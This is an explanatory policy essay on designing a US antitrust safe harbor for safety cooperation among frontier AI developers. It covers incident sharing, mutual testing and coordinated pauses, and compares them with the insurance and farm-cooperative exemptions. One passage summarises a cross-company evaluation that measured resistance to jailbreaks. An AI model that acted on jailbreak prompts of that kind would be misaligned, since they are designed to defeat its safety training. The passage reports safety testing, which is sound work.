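# Designing an antitrust safe harbor in statute for AI safety agreements

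## What antitrust law forbids and why AI developers ask for protection

An antitrust safe harbor for AI safety agreements is a proposed rule of US law that would let competing AI developers cooperate on safety without facing liability for restraining competition. It would mainly affect the few companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies may want to warn each other about dangerous incidents, test each other's systems, or agree to withhold a model. But courts and enforcers have long been suspicious of agreements between rivals in any industry.

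### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The core federal antitrust statutes are the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act and Federal Trade Commission Act, both of 1914. The most important provision for agreements between rivals is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which makes illegal "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court long ago read the statute to reach only unreasonable restraints. Taken literally, it would cover a great deal of ordinary commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives the example of two people who form a partnership, which in some sense restrains trade. To win under Section 1, a plaintiff must prove that separate firms made an agreement that unreasonably restrains trade.

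The agreement does not have to be a signed contract. A Justice Department manual on criminal cases, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), requires only a "meeting of the minds" between two competitors. The agreement is itself the offense, so prosecutors do not have to show that anyone carried it out. But companies that watch one another and separately arrive at the same conduct have not made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a complaint based on such parallel conduct.

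The requirement of separate firms is simple to apply here. Section 1 does not cover a decision that Google's managers make among themselves to postpone a model, but it applies if they agree on the release date with OpenAI.

Whether a restraint is unreasonable depends on which of two tests the court uses. Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors are illegal without proof of harm, and the court hears no justification for them. Price fixing, bid rigging and dividing up markets fall under this rule. Felstead gives the example of two developers who agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price so that both can keep funding safety research. Their good motive would probably not make the agreement legal.

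Courts judge most other agreements, and most antitrust cases, under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Suppose instead that two developers design a common test for whether a model will help someone build a weapon. A court would consider whether the work weakens their rivalry, for instance because the engineers also swap release dates or pricing plans, and whether it gives customers better products. Felstead thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that courts would uphold most safety collaboration under the rule of reason.

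Coordinated delay, an agreement between AI developers to postpone or limit the training, release or use of models, is much harder to defend. It has the form of an output restriction, in which competitors agree to make, develop or release less than they otherwise would. The Supreme Court wrote in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn output limits per se. It declined to apply the per se rule to the college sports association in that case, because competing teams cannot hold a contest without agreeing on some rules, but it still struck down the association's restraint under the rule of reason. Whether AI developers could claim a similar exception is an open question.

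### Who can sue, and for what

Four kinds of plaintiff can enforce these rules. A decision by one of them to leave an agreement alone does not bind the others.

| Plaintiff | Legal route | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Sherman Act and Clayton Act | Criminal fines of up to $100 million for a company and $1 million for a person; up to 10 years in prison; civil injunctions; damages for the government's own losses |
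| FTC | Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" | Civil orders to stop the conduct; no criminal penalties |
| State attorneys general | Federal law, on behalf of their residents; their own state antitrust laws | Treble damages under federal law; injunctions; whatever state law adds |
| Private plaintiffs | Clayton Act; state antitrust laws | Treble damages; injunctions |

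The criminal fine can exceed $100 million, reaching twice what the conspirators gained or twice what their victims lost. In practice, the Department of Justice reserves prosecution for "naked" per se offenses such as price fixing. A coordinated delay is closer to these offenses than joint testing is, because agreements to limit output are a per se category. Even so, a delay that companies announce publicly for safety reasons would be an unusual case to bring before a jury, and joint testing is very different from anything the Department prosecutes.

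Private suits are probably the larger worry. Businesses and individuals bring most antitrust cases, and those who win receive treble damages, so subscribers who proved that an unlawful delay had cost them $200 million would collect $600 million. On September 18, 2026, four consumers filed a class action in California, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want treble damages and an injunction. They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

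### The agreements that developers have in mind

The safety agreements under discussion are mostly of five kinds:

- Sharing incidents and threat data, where developers tell each other about failures, near misses and attacks so that others can avoid the same mistake.
- Testing each other's models, where one company's staff look for dangerous behavior that the model's own makers may have overlooked.
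- Common evaluation standards, where developers settle on the same tests and methods, so that outsiders can compare results across companies.
- Pooled computing for safety research, where companies share expensive hardware so that smaller developers can afford thorough testing and larger ones have less reason to skimp on it.
- Coordinated delay, where developers agree to stop or hold back work, for example when a model crosses a danger threshold, until someone has investigated and fixed the problem.

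Some of this cooperation already happens. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members have had an information-sharing arrangement since 2025. Felstead found very few public details of how the arrangement works.

In the best-documented case of mutual testing, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety evaluations on the other's publicly released models in the summer of 2025. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The Claude models did well at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it, but they resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) less well than two of OpenAI's reasoning models. On tests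 of whether a model invents facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while the OpenAI models refused less and made more errors.

OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's tests had identified several weaknesses in OpenAI's models, generally ones it was already working on, and had covered specialized situations outside its usual tests, such as whistleblowing. That is a modest benefit, reported by a company describing its own project. The exercise seems to raise little antitrust concern, since neither company had to discuss prices, customers or release dates, and both published their findings. Testing unreleased models raises harder questions. It is more useful because the developer can still change course, but it also shows a rival what is coming and perhaps when. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, raises the possibility that the two companies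 tested only public models because they feared regulators.

### Why act together

The main argument for cooperation is that each company, acting sensibly on its own, may take risks that all of them would prefer to avoid. Economists call this a collective-action problem. Suppose two developers each have a new model ready and would like another three months to test it. The outcome is worth 3 to each company if both wait and 1 if neither does. If only one waits, it loses customers and the untested rival model goes out anyway, so the outcome is worth 0 to that company and 4 to its rival. Each company does better by releasing now, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3 if the rival waits, 1 rather than 0 if it does not), so both release and get 1 instead of 3.

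A promise to pause works only if each side can check that the other is keeping it. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the commitments, notices, verification and penalties for cheating that would keep a pause in place are also the evidence a plaintiff needs to prove an agreement under Section 1.

To show that the model fits the industry, Felstead cites the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to the early calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach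 researchers much about the dangers, so extra time would have been of little use. If others thought the same, the letter's failure shows little about whether developers trusted each other.

There is also evidence that companies will sometimes slow down alone. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI paused some model work in August 2026 after finding that a coming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to carry on. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined possible legislation that would include limits on the pace of AI development, and wrote that Anthropic had already taken first steps toward following it, voluntarily and on its own. Amodei also describes a "race to the top", in which good safety practice attracts recruits and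 rivals copy it to compete for them. His evidence is Anthropic's own experience of hiring. So the payoffs are not always as bleak as in the example, at least for short pauses. Long pauses are harder to sustain alone, because the company falls further behind with every month that a rival keeps going. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one developer would mainly change who is in front.

None of these solo steps raises a Section 1 problem, even if fewer models reach customers, because a company that decides for itself has made no agreement. Stopping work because a law requires it does not raise one either.

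The line is less clear when companies announce their intentions to each other in public. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too, which a hostile lawyer could read as an offer. The *Buist* plaintiffs make this kind of argument, alleging that the companies reached an agreement in public. Stan reports that they treat Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow down and the response from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as acceptance. They say the agreement was confirmed when OpenAI's policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

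### From asking for guidance to asking for an exemption

In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators only for guidance on what safety coordination existing law allows. The worry then was mostly about legal uncertainty, and a Supreme Court decision gives it some support. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) cites *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), in which the justices warned that the threat of criminal punishment could scare businesses away from useful conduct close to the legal line.

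The requests have since grown. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that some forms of coordination on the pace of development are "legally challenging" and will need government support, and he called for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term, "moat-digging", implies that the companies want to keep challengers out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A narrow waiver for conversations is very different from a broad exemption for a slowdown, and much of the drafting problem is deciding where between the two a statute should fall.

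### What a safe harbor is and what its drafter must decide

A safe harbor is a rule that protects conduct from liability if it meets stated conditions. Until December 2024, the two federal agencies' guidelines included safe harbors called "safety zones", under which the agencies presumed a collaboration lawful if, for example, the partners together held no more than 20% of the market. The largest AI developers would have struggled to qualify, and the guidelines did not bind private plaintiffs. Congress can pass a statute that binds every plaintiff in the table above. It can also go further and enact an exemption, which removes some conduct wholly or partly from the scope of the antitrust laws.

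The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which members of Congress introduced on July 23, 2026 (the 2026 bill), is one attempt. Anyone drafting or judging such a statute has to decide:

- whether a statute is needed at all, when agencies could issue new guidance and much safety work may already be lawful;
- which lessons to take from the exemptions that Congress gave other industries;
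- which agreements to cover, and above all whether to include coordinated delay;
- whether companies must simply notify the government, obtain a certificate, or wait for approval before they act;
- how strong to make the protection, which could be a full exemption, a guarantee of the rule of reason, detrebling (limiting a plaintiff's recovery to the actual loss), or an affirmative defense that the company must raise and prove;
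- what to publish, given that some findings, such as a method for making a model give dangerous help, are themselves risky to spread;
- how to stop companies from using safety meetings to settle prices, customers or product plans;
- when the law should expire, and what Congress should have to know before renewing it.

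## Deciding whether a statute is needed

A statute's task depends on how the law already treats the agreement. If the agreement is unlawful now, Congress must change the law before companies can safely make it. If its legality is uncertain, Congress can settle the question. If it is lawful but companies avoid it out of fear, they need only reassurance, which an agency might provide more easily than Congress. AI developers are considering agreements of all three kinds.

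### What current law probably allows

| Agreement | Likely position today | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incidents and threat data | Lawful but feared | No limit on price or output, if the talks stay on dangers |
| Testing each other's released models | Lawful but feared | Reveals little about future plans |
| Pooled computing for safety research | Lawful but feared | Adds research that smaller developers could not afford |
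| Common evaluation methods | Lawful but feared | Each company still decides what to do about a bad result |
| Testing each other's unreleased models | Uncertain | Shows a rival what is coming and perhaps when |
| An industry rule against building models that fail a test | Uncertain | Resembles a joint refusal to make a product |
| Pauses triggered by a shared auditor | Uncertain | One company's failed test reduces another's output |
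| A binding mutual promise to delay | Probably unlawful | An output restriction, with safety as its main excuse |

Agreements to share threat data or test released models are among the least risky under antitrust law because they don't require a company to sell less, charge more or delay a release. But a company's lawyers still have to guess whether the talks will turn to release dates or prices.

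Common tests are similar as long as developers use them only to measure. The antitrust problem arises when developers also agree on how to respond to a bad score. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, considers a professional body, like the American Medical Association, that forbids its members to build unsafe AI. The paper makes a plausible case for judging such a ban under the rule of reason if the body is correcting a market failure and the ban does not directly affect price or output. That last condition is hard to meet with a rule against making something. The paper does not argue that the ban would survive the rule of reason.

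Responses to a single problem can fall into all three groups. One example is distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Developers who swap lists of suspicious accounts are sharing threat data. If they agree to cut off the same customers, the agreement is close to a boycott, which courts usually condemn per se. They might also agree to offer new models only to trusted partners for the first few months, so that foreign rivals have nothing to copy. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* supports such arrangements but says they could resemble an output restriction. It raises the same concern about companies that jointly give the government more than 30 days to examine a model before release.

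The legal risk of a pause depends on how firmly the companies commit to it. Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. Work resumes when the model meets defined safety thresholds. The scheme carries little antitrust risk if each developer decides for itself whether to stop, but a joint contract to stop risks per se condemnation. Felstead finds it easier to defend a version in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, though the effect on output is much the same.

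### Why safety is a poor defense for a delay

The Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) largely prevents developers from defending a delay under the rule of reason by arguing that it protects the public. The Society had 69,000 members, including about 12,000 consulting engineers, who worked on projects such as bridges, factories and airports. Its code of ethics forbade them to give clients prices that could be compared before choosing an engineer. The Society admitted the ban but argued that competing on price would lead engineers to do inferior work, and that awarding jobs to the lowest bidder would endanger the public.

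The trial court never examined whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that it did not have to. Under the rule of reason, a court asks only how an agreement affects competition. Congress had already decided that competition benefits the public, in safety as well as in price, and Justice Stevens wrote for the Court that judges may not reopen that decision. He called the Society's defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He added that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if made badly, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute.

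This reasoning does little to undermine the sharing of incident reports, because nobody defends that sharing by saying that competition should be weaker. A coordinated delay has to be defended that way. If each developer releases too early because it fears its rivals will do so, then competition is making the product dangerous, and the engineers made the same argument about bridges. The Court observed that the bidding ban could serve its purpose only if it kept prices up, and a delay likewise protects people only if the model reaches customers later than it otherwise would.

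Developers might reply that a delay changes only when they compete. The Society made a similar argument. It said its ban merely regulated timing, like the grain exchange rule that the Court had upheld in *Chicago Board of Trade* (1918), because clients could still bargain over the fee after picking an engineer. The Court disagreed because bargaining with one seller is no substitute for rivalry between several, and because it had upheld the exchange rule only after concluding that the rule was good for competition. The first reason applies poorly to AI, since the developers would compete for the same customers as soon as the delay ended. The second still applies, so the companies would have to show that waiting improved competition as well as safety.

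Felstead suggests that a court might treat a monitored pause more leniently, because the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. This argument has some force, since the Court trusts competition because buyers can choose a safer product, and the victims of an AI-assisted attack had no such choice. But people who drive across a badly designed bridge did not choose the engineer either, and the Court mentioned harm to "the public at large" just before it refused to make an exception.

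The decision leaves a little room. In a footnote, the Court said that judges had upheld safety-related limits on how a company markets a product when the limits had no anticompetitive effect and were ancillary to protecting the public. Two of the eight justices who took part, Blackmun and Rehnquist, wanted to leave more flexibility for professions' own ethical rules. Neither point would do much to reassure a lawyer reviewing a contract between OpenAI and Google to hold back their next models.

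According to the Court, the claim that an industry would work better with less competition "is properly addressed to Congress", which had already exempted farm cooperatives and insurers, among others. So only a statute can reliably protect a binding delay. Such protection is not necessarily a good idea, since the engineers' case shows that an industry can sincerely defend a rule on safety grounds even though the rule props up its prices.

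### The evidence that fear prevents cooperation

For agreements that are probably lawful already, the argument for a statute depends on whether fear of antitrust law is stopping companies from making them. The most specific evidence comes from Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, who testified under oath to a House subcommittee on June 4, 2026. According to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, Meserole said that American models' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, and suggested that distillation was part of the reason. The information needed to counter distillation is scattered among many companies. Because of antitrust law, the Forum's members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify it, and Meserole said "we have not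 had a conversation" about countering it.

Just Security reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have for years called for government action and suggested that antitrust concerns hold back their cooperation on security. In off-the-record meetings, employees of some leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason they don't cooperate more. Part of the problem is speed. An engineer who finds a flaw that probably affects a rival's model may want to call someone there the same day. But the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to approve such calls in advance, and a busy engineer may give up rather than wait for a review. This is probably a bigger problem for startups, which have fewer lawyers.

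Nearly everyone who gave this evidence has an interest in the outcome. The Forum's six members are all companies that would benefit from protection, although it has a policy against lobbying and Meserole declined to argue for particular measures. The Just Security article comes from people who had drafted an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which also advised the sponsors of the 2026 bill. People who were not present cannot check the off-the-record remarks.

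Meserole is an interested witness, but was in a good position to know what the members had and had not discussed, and the testimony is specific enough that a member company could contradict it. It is good evidence that legal caution kept one subject off the agenda. It is much weaker evidence that the caution was justified, since the lawyers may have misread the law, and weaker still as evidence of how much the companies would have shared if their lawyers had been less cautious.

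Rivals might also keep information from each other for reasons that an antitrust statute would not remove. The most obvious is commercial secrecy. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that companies fighting distillation share account indicators, network origins, behavioral patterns and disguised versions of users' prompts. A competitor could also use such data to learn something about who uses a model and where its defenses are weak. Just Security concedes that competitive pressures and personal rivalries may limit cooperation as well. Meserole (2026), *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, lists two further obstacles alongside antitrust: export control law, and doubt about when information that companies volunteer to the government might become public.

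One way to tell whether companies withhold information because they fear antitrust liability or because they want secrecy is to look at what they publish on their own, which Section 1 does not restrict. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed distillation campaigns in 2026, and Sandra Joyce of Google told the June hearing that her group publishes a report on AI threats every quarter. So the companies do share some information. But attackers can read public reports too, so the most useful details may have to be shared privately, and if a company doesn't share them, either its lawyers' caution or its managers' wish for secrecy could explain why.

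The Forum's members already share information under existing antitrust law, which complicates the claim that the law deters them from cooperating. Their arrangement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers. Distillation may make their lawyers more nervous because it threatens the companies' revenue as well as national security, so joint action against it looks more like rivals defending a market. On this evidence, antitrust law does deter some valuable discussions, but nobody has measured how many. Meserole asked for clear guidance, but that does not prove guidance would be enough, since a group that avoids lobbying might not have asked for more anyway.

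### What agencies and standards bodies could do instead

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers can do more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection. The main routes differ in speed and in whom they bind.

| Route | Speed | Whom it binds | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| New collaboration guidelines | Under revision since February 2026 | No court, state or private plaintiff | Routine sharing and testing |
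| Business review letter | Often months | No one outside the Justice Department | A standing arrangement, planned in advance |
| FTC advisory opinion | Often months | No one outside the FTC | A standing arrangement, planned in advance |
| Standards body | Members can start without permission | No plaintiff or court | Common tests and methods |
| Statute | As fast as Congress | Every plaintiff, if Congress chooses | Anything, including delay |

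New guidelines would reach the most companies at once. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the previous guidelines, issued in 2000, because they did not reflect later court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis, according to Cadwalader's *In a Once-in-a-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment*. Andrew Ferguson, now the chairman of the FTC, dissented from the withdrawal. The law firm Wiley wrote in *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* that the withdrawal left a notable gap. On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines, and the FTC listed information and data sharing among the subjects that might need attention. RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and scholars at two other free-market institutions were among those who urged the agencies to address AI security.

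The agencies have been slow to answer. They were still revising the guidelines in July, and they had issued nothing on collaboration over AI security risks when Just Security's article appeared some time after July 23. A senior American official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether the collaborations were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In mid-November, nearly nine months after the inquiry opened, antitrust experts were still discussing guidance on such collaborations as a future possibility.

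Guidance can change behavior without binding anyone. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts what the new guidelines should cover, and several wanted safe harbors restored. One praised a 1996 policy statement on health care that set out when competitors could exchange price and cost information, and wrote that many lawyers had relied on it for nearly three decades, well beyond health care. A similar nonbinding statement on threat data might reassure AI developers. But the agencies can withdraw such guidance, as they did in 2024, and a company may then have to defend an old arrangement when enforcers are less sympathetic.

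Companies can get a more specific answer from a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge proposed conduct, or from an FTC advisory opinion. Just Security considers both too slow for urgent problems because they often take months. That is surely right about an incident that engineers must deal with this week. The delay matters less for a permanent channel or a program of mutual tests, which companies could describe once and then use for years. Approval of the channel could even cover urgent calls if the companies explained in advance who would talk to whom and about what.

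Standards bodies can begin work without a government decision, and one expert on the Chamber's panel thought such a body might deal with safety concerns under existing law. But these bodies do not confer antitrust immunity. The engineers' society lost its antitrust case even though it was a respected professional organization with a written code of ethics.

### Whether guidance would be enough

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its experts, who include former senior enforcers from seven administrations, about a case in which competing AI firms agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. It asked whether antitrust law should treat this as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption, and that the most common answer was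 to oppose an exemption but welcome guidance.

Respondents gave several reasons against an exemption. Some pointed to a long tradition of disfavoring exemptions. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another expected technology to soon overtake any rules Congress wrote, and preferred agency guidance, which is easier to amend or withdraw. One preferred to address the dangers of AI through advance regulation, because developers have shown they lack the right incentives. That would also avoid the antitrust problem. But at least one respondent was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination.

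The survey's arguments are more useful than its numbers. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and did not publish the members' names or how many there were. It also offered "an exemption or guidance" as a single option, although the two are very different. The question was about slowing releases, so opposition to an exemption there is weak evidence of how the panel would view protection for threat data.

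The experts also disagreed about whether agencies and courts could use the ordinary rule of reason to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel. Several thought they could, but one replied that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids them to weigh harm to competition against benefits unrelated to competition. If that is correct, guidance can reassure companies about testing and information sharing, where they do not need the safety defense, but it has no sound legal basis for approving a delay that harms competition. The agencies could promise not to sue over such a delay, but their promise would not make it lawful.

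OpenAI's refusal to wait for a waiver gives some support to the view that companies can manage without a statute, although Altman also welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. The refusal weakens any claim that antitrust law makes all cooperation impossible. But Altman named no particular agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers might still reject some forms of cooperation, especially a binding delay. Hanley and Rao, who want no exemption, also think companies can hold properly structured safety talks in the meantime.

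Supporters of a statute answer that guidance states only the agencies' position, so a company that follows it may still face suits from states and private plaintiffs. The *Buist* suit shows how quickly private plaintiffs can sue. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed it six days after the leaders of the three other companies publicly answered Amodei's essay, which is when most of the alleged coordination took place. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

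The supporters are right on the narrow point. No federal agency brought this case, and neither guidelines nor a business review letter would have prevented the four subscribers from filing it. The plaintiffs also sued strikingly quickly, given that they were relying largely on an essay and some replies to it. Lawyers who tell AI companies that private suits are a real danger can now cite this case.

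But the filing doesn't show that the plaintiffs will win. The latest reports, from September 2026, describe a new complaint with a proposed class and mention no ruling. The plaintiffs still have to prove that public statements amounted to an agreement. Their complaint is also about a slowdown, so it is poor evidence that anyone would sue over shared threat data or mutual testing. They don't seem to object to slower AI as such. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they say they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

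It is also unclear how much a safe harbor would have helped these defendants. If they deny making an agreement, they have little use for a law that protects agreements, and they can already ask the judge to dismiss the case for lack of one. A statute would matter more to companies that openly sign a safety agreement and then face the same kind of complaint. It could affect whether they get the case dismissed in a few months or spend years proving that they met the law's conditions, though it could not prevent anyone from filing the complaint.

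## What earlier industry exemptions did

Congress has exempted groups and industries from the antitrust laws since 1914, and some of those statutes have been in force long enough to see how they worked out. Varney (2011), then the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, counted about thirty that exempt some conduct from antitrust law, limit how far the law applies to it, or reduce the penalties. Many are narrow, such as the one for the program that matches new doctors with hospitals. Two of the broadest, the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 for insurance and the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 for farm cooperatives, cover whole lines of business. The broad exemption that AI companies were reportedly seeking in October 2026 would be more like these two than the narrow ones.

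### The three conditions of the insurance exemption

Congress passed McCarran-Ferguson the year after the Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law applied to insurers, who until then had answered mainly to the states. The text, in the United States Code's *Regulation of Insurance* (2023), protects an insurer's conduct from federal antitrust law on three conditions:

- The conduct is part of the "business of insurance".
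- State law regulates that business.
- The conduct is not a boycott, coercion or intimidation, or an agreement to commit one.

Congress did not define the "business of insurance," so courts set its limits case by case and narrowed it over the decades. In *Group Life & Health Insurance v. Royal Drug* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an insurer's contracts with pharmacies over drug prices fell outside the term, even though the contracts helped keep the insurer's costs down. According to GAO (2005), Congress's audit office, the term now covers only ratemaking, other core functions unique to insurance, and activities directly tied to the relationship between insurer and policyholder.

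Insurers have found the second condition easier to meet. In *FTC v. National Casualty* (1958), the Supreme Court accepted state statutes that banned deceptive insurance advertising and authorized officials to enforce the ban, without requiring proof that they had done so. A state can therefore displace federal antitrust law without doing much supervising.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the boycott condition in *St. Paul Fire & Marine Insurance v. Barry* (1978). Doctors in Rhode Island alleged that three malpractice insurers had refused to sell them any policy to force them to accept new terms set by a fourth. The Court held that this could be a boycott even though the targets were customers rather than rival insurers. The same clause in an AI statute would put developers at legal risk if they agreed to cut off customers they suspect of distillation, so Congress would have to protect such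 agreements explicitly if it wants to allow them.

### Shared loss data and the price of immunity

The best argument for the insurance exemption is that it helps small companies compete. An insurer sets its premiums by predicting claims, but one that covers two thousand houses may go years without a serious fire and then have three in one winter, so its own records are a poor guide. Defenders of the McCarran-Ferguson exemption say it lets insurers pool their data on past and projected losses, and that without the pool small insurers could not judge risks well enough to compete with large ones.

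The Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress set up to review antitrust law, considered this argument in its 2007 *AMC Final Report*. It replied that even without the exemption, courts would judge data pooling under the rule of reason, so insurers would run the same risk as companies that share data in any other industry. This reply is convincing for records of past claims but less reassuring for projections, since insurers who share a forecast of next year's costs have gone some way toward sharing next year's prices. The Open Markets Institute (2018), which wants Congress to repeal the exemption, makes the same point about the rule of reason and expects useful data sharing to survive.

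The Commission based its answer on a legal argument, though, rather than a comparison of premiums with and without the exemption. Such measurements are lacking partly because enforcers have little reason to study an industry they cannot sue. In *Statutory Immunities and Exemptions* (Abbott 2005), FTC staff told the Commission that the agency did not monitor many of the exempt industries and could not assess them without further study. Deborah Platt Majoras, then the FTC's chairman, testified that such studies take a great deal of money and staff.

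The Justice Department has cited an analysis of freight rates in states that continued to regulate trucking. The analysis separated the effects of three policies on rates for shipments too small to fill a truck. Limits on who could enter the business raised rates by more than 20%, rate regulation by 5%, and antitrust immunity for certain conduct by about 12%. A 12% increase is expensive for customers, but the government was also limiting new competition in these markets. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how immunity would affect insurance premiums, and weaker evidence of how it would affect the price of AI subscriptions.

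### What Congress kept when it repealed part of the Act

Congress withdrew most of the protection for health insurance almost 76 years after granting it. A repeal bill passed the House overwhelmingly in 2017 but never received a vote in the Senate, according to Fox Rothschild's *Legislation Repeals Federal Antitrust Immunity for the Health Insurance Business*. The next attempt succeeded despite opposition from the insurance industry. The House passed the Competitive Health Insurance Reform Act in September 2020, the Senate passed it in December, and the president signed it on January 13, 2021 (Justice Department, 2021). Life, property and casualty insurers kept the exemption.

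Even health and dental insurers kept protection for four activities. They may still agree to:

- collect and distribute historical loss data, meaning claims paid and reserves held for claims already reported;
- work out a loss development factor, which adjusts those reserves to what the claims will finally cost;
- perform actuarial services, if the agreement does not involve a restraint of trade;
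- write standard policy forms, if nobody has to use them.

This list is a better model for an AI statute than the 1945 text. It names specific acts, most of which concern facts about the past. It omits projected losses, which defenders had also wanted to share. The fourth item protects a common document only while each insurer remains free to ignore it, and a clause on common evaluation methods could use the same condition. The third item is less well drafted. An agreement that restrains no trade was never illegal under the Sherman Act, so a company that relies on this protection still has to show that its agreement restrains no trade, which the protection was supposed to make unnecessary.

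NADP, a trade group for dental plans, told its members in *McCarran-Ferguson Repeal Signed Into Law* that the repeal might not expose them to more risk, because dental insurers generally did not do the things the exemption covered. NADP speaks for only a small part of the industry, but its comment suggests that at least some of the exemption had become unnecessary long before Congress removed it.

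### Who qualifies as a farm cooperative

Congress passed the Capper-Volstead Act in 1922 because farms were too small and too numerous to bargain with the much larger companies that bought and processed their crops. Farmers had responded by selling together through cooperatives, but in the early 1900s some state courts upheld antitrust charges against them. The Act allows farmers to process, prepare for market, handle and market their products jointly, which includes agreeing on the price.

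Under the *Act of February 18, 1922*, the association must work for the mutual benefit of its members as producers. It must either give each member one vote or limit dividends to 8%. It also may not handle more produce, by value, from outsiders than from members.

Courts have been strict about membership. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that a cooperative loses its antitrust protection if "even one" member is not a producer, according to the 2022 opinion in *Winn Dixie v. Eastern Mushroom*, a suit against a mushroom cooperative. A cooperative whose members all qualify can still lose protection by making an agreement with someone who does not farm.

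This rule keeps food companies from using the farmers' exemption. It could cause real harm in an AI statute because a serious safety agreement would probably include outsiders, such as an auditor, a university laboratory or a cloud provider. If the statute protected only agreements "among developers" and a court followed the farm cases, one auditor's signature could expose every other party to treble damages.

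### The supervisor that waited for complaints

Congress worried that farmers might abuse the exemption, so it gave the Secretary of Agriculture the job of preventing this. If the Secretary has reason to believe that a cooperative is monopolizing or restraining trade so much that a price is "unduly enhanced", the Secretary must serve a complaint and hold a hearing, and can then order the cooperative to stop. If the cooperative does not comply within 30 days, the matter goes to federal court, where the Justice Department enforces the order.

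GAO's *Dairy Cooperatives* (1990) reports that in the 68 years after Congress passed the Act, the Department of Agriculture received eight complaints, investigated them, and dismissed them all. The department did not monitor cooperatives' prices, so it learned of possible problems only through complaints.

Officials gave GAO several explanations for why there had been only eight complaints. Few people knew that the complaint procedure existed. Those who did could often do better in court, where they did not have to prove that a price was unduly high and might win treble damages. Courts had also reviewed more than 60 cases on the rights and duties of cooperatives. Senior officials also thought that cooperatives had seldom been able to exploit the public. The small number of complaints is consistent with that view, but one would also expect it if the office was not looking for violations.

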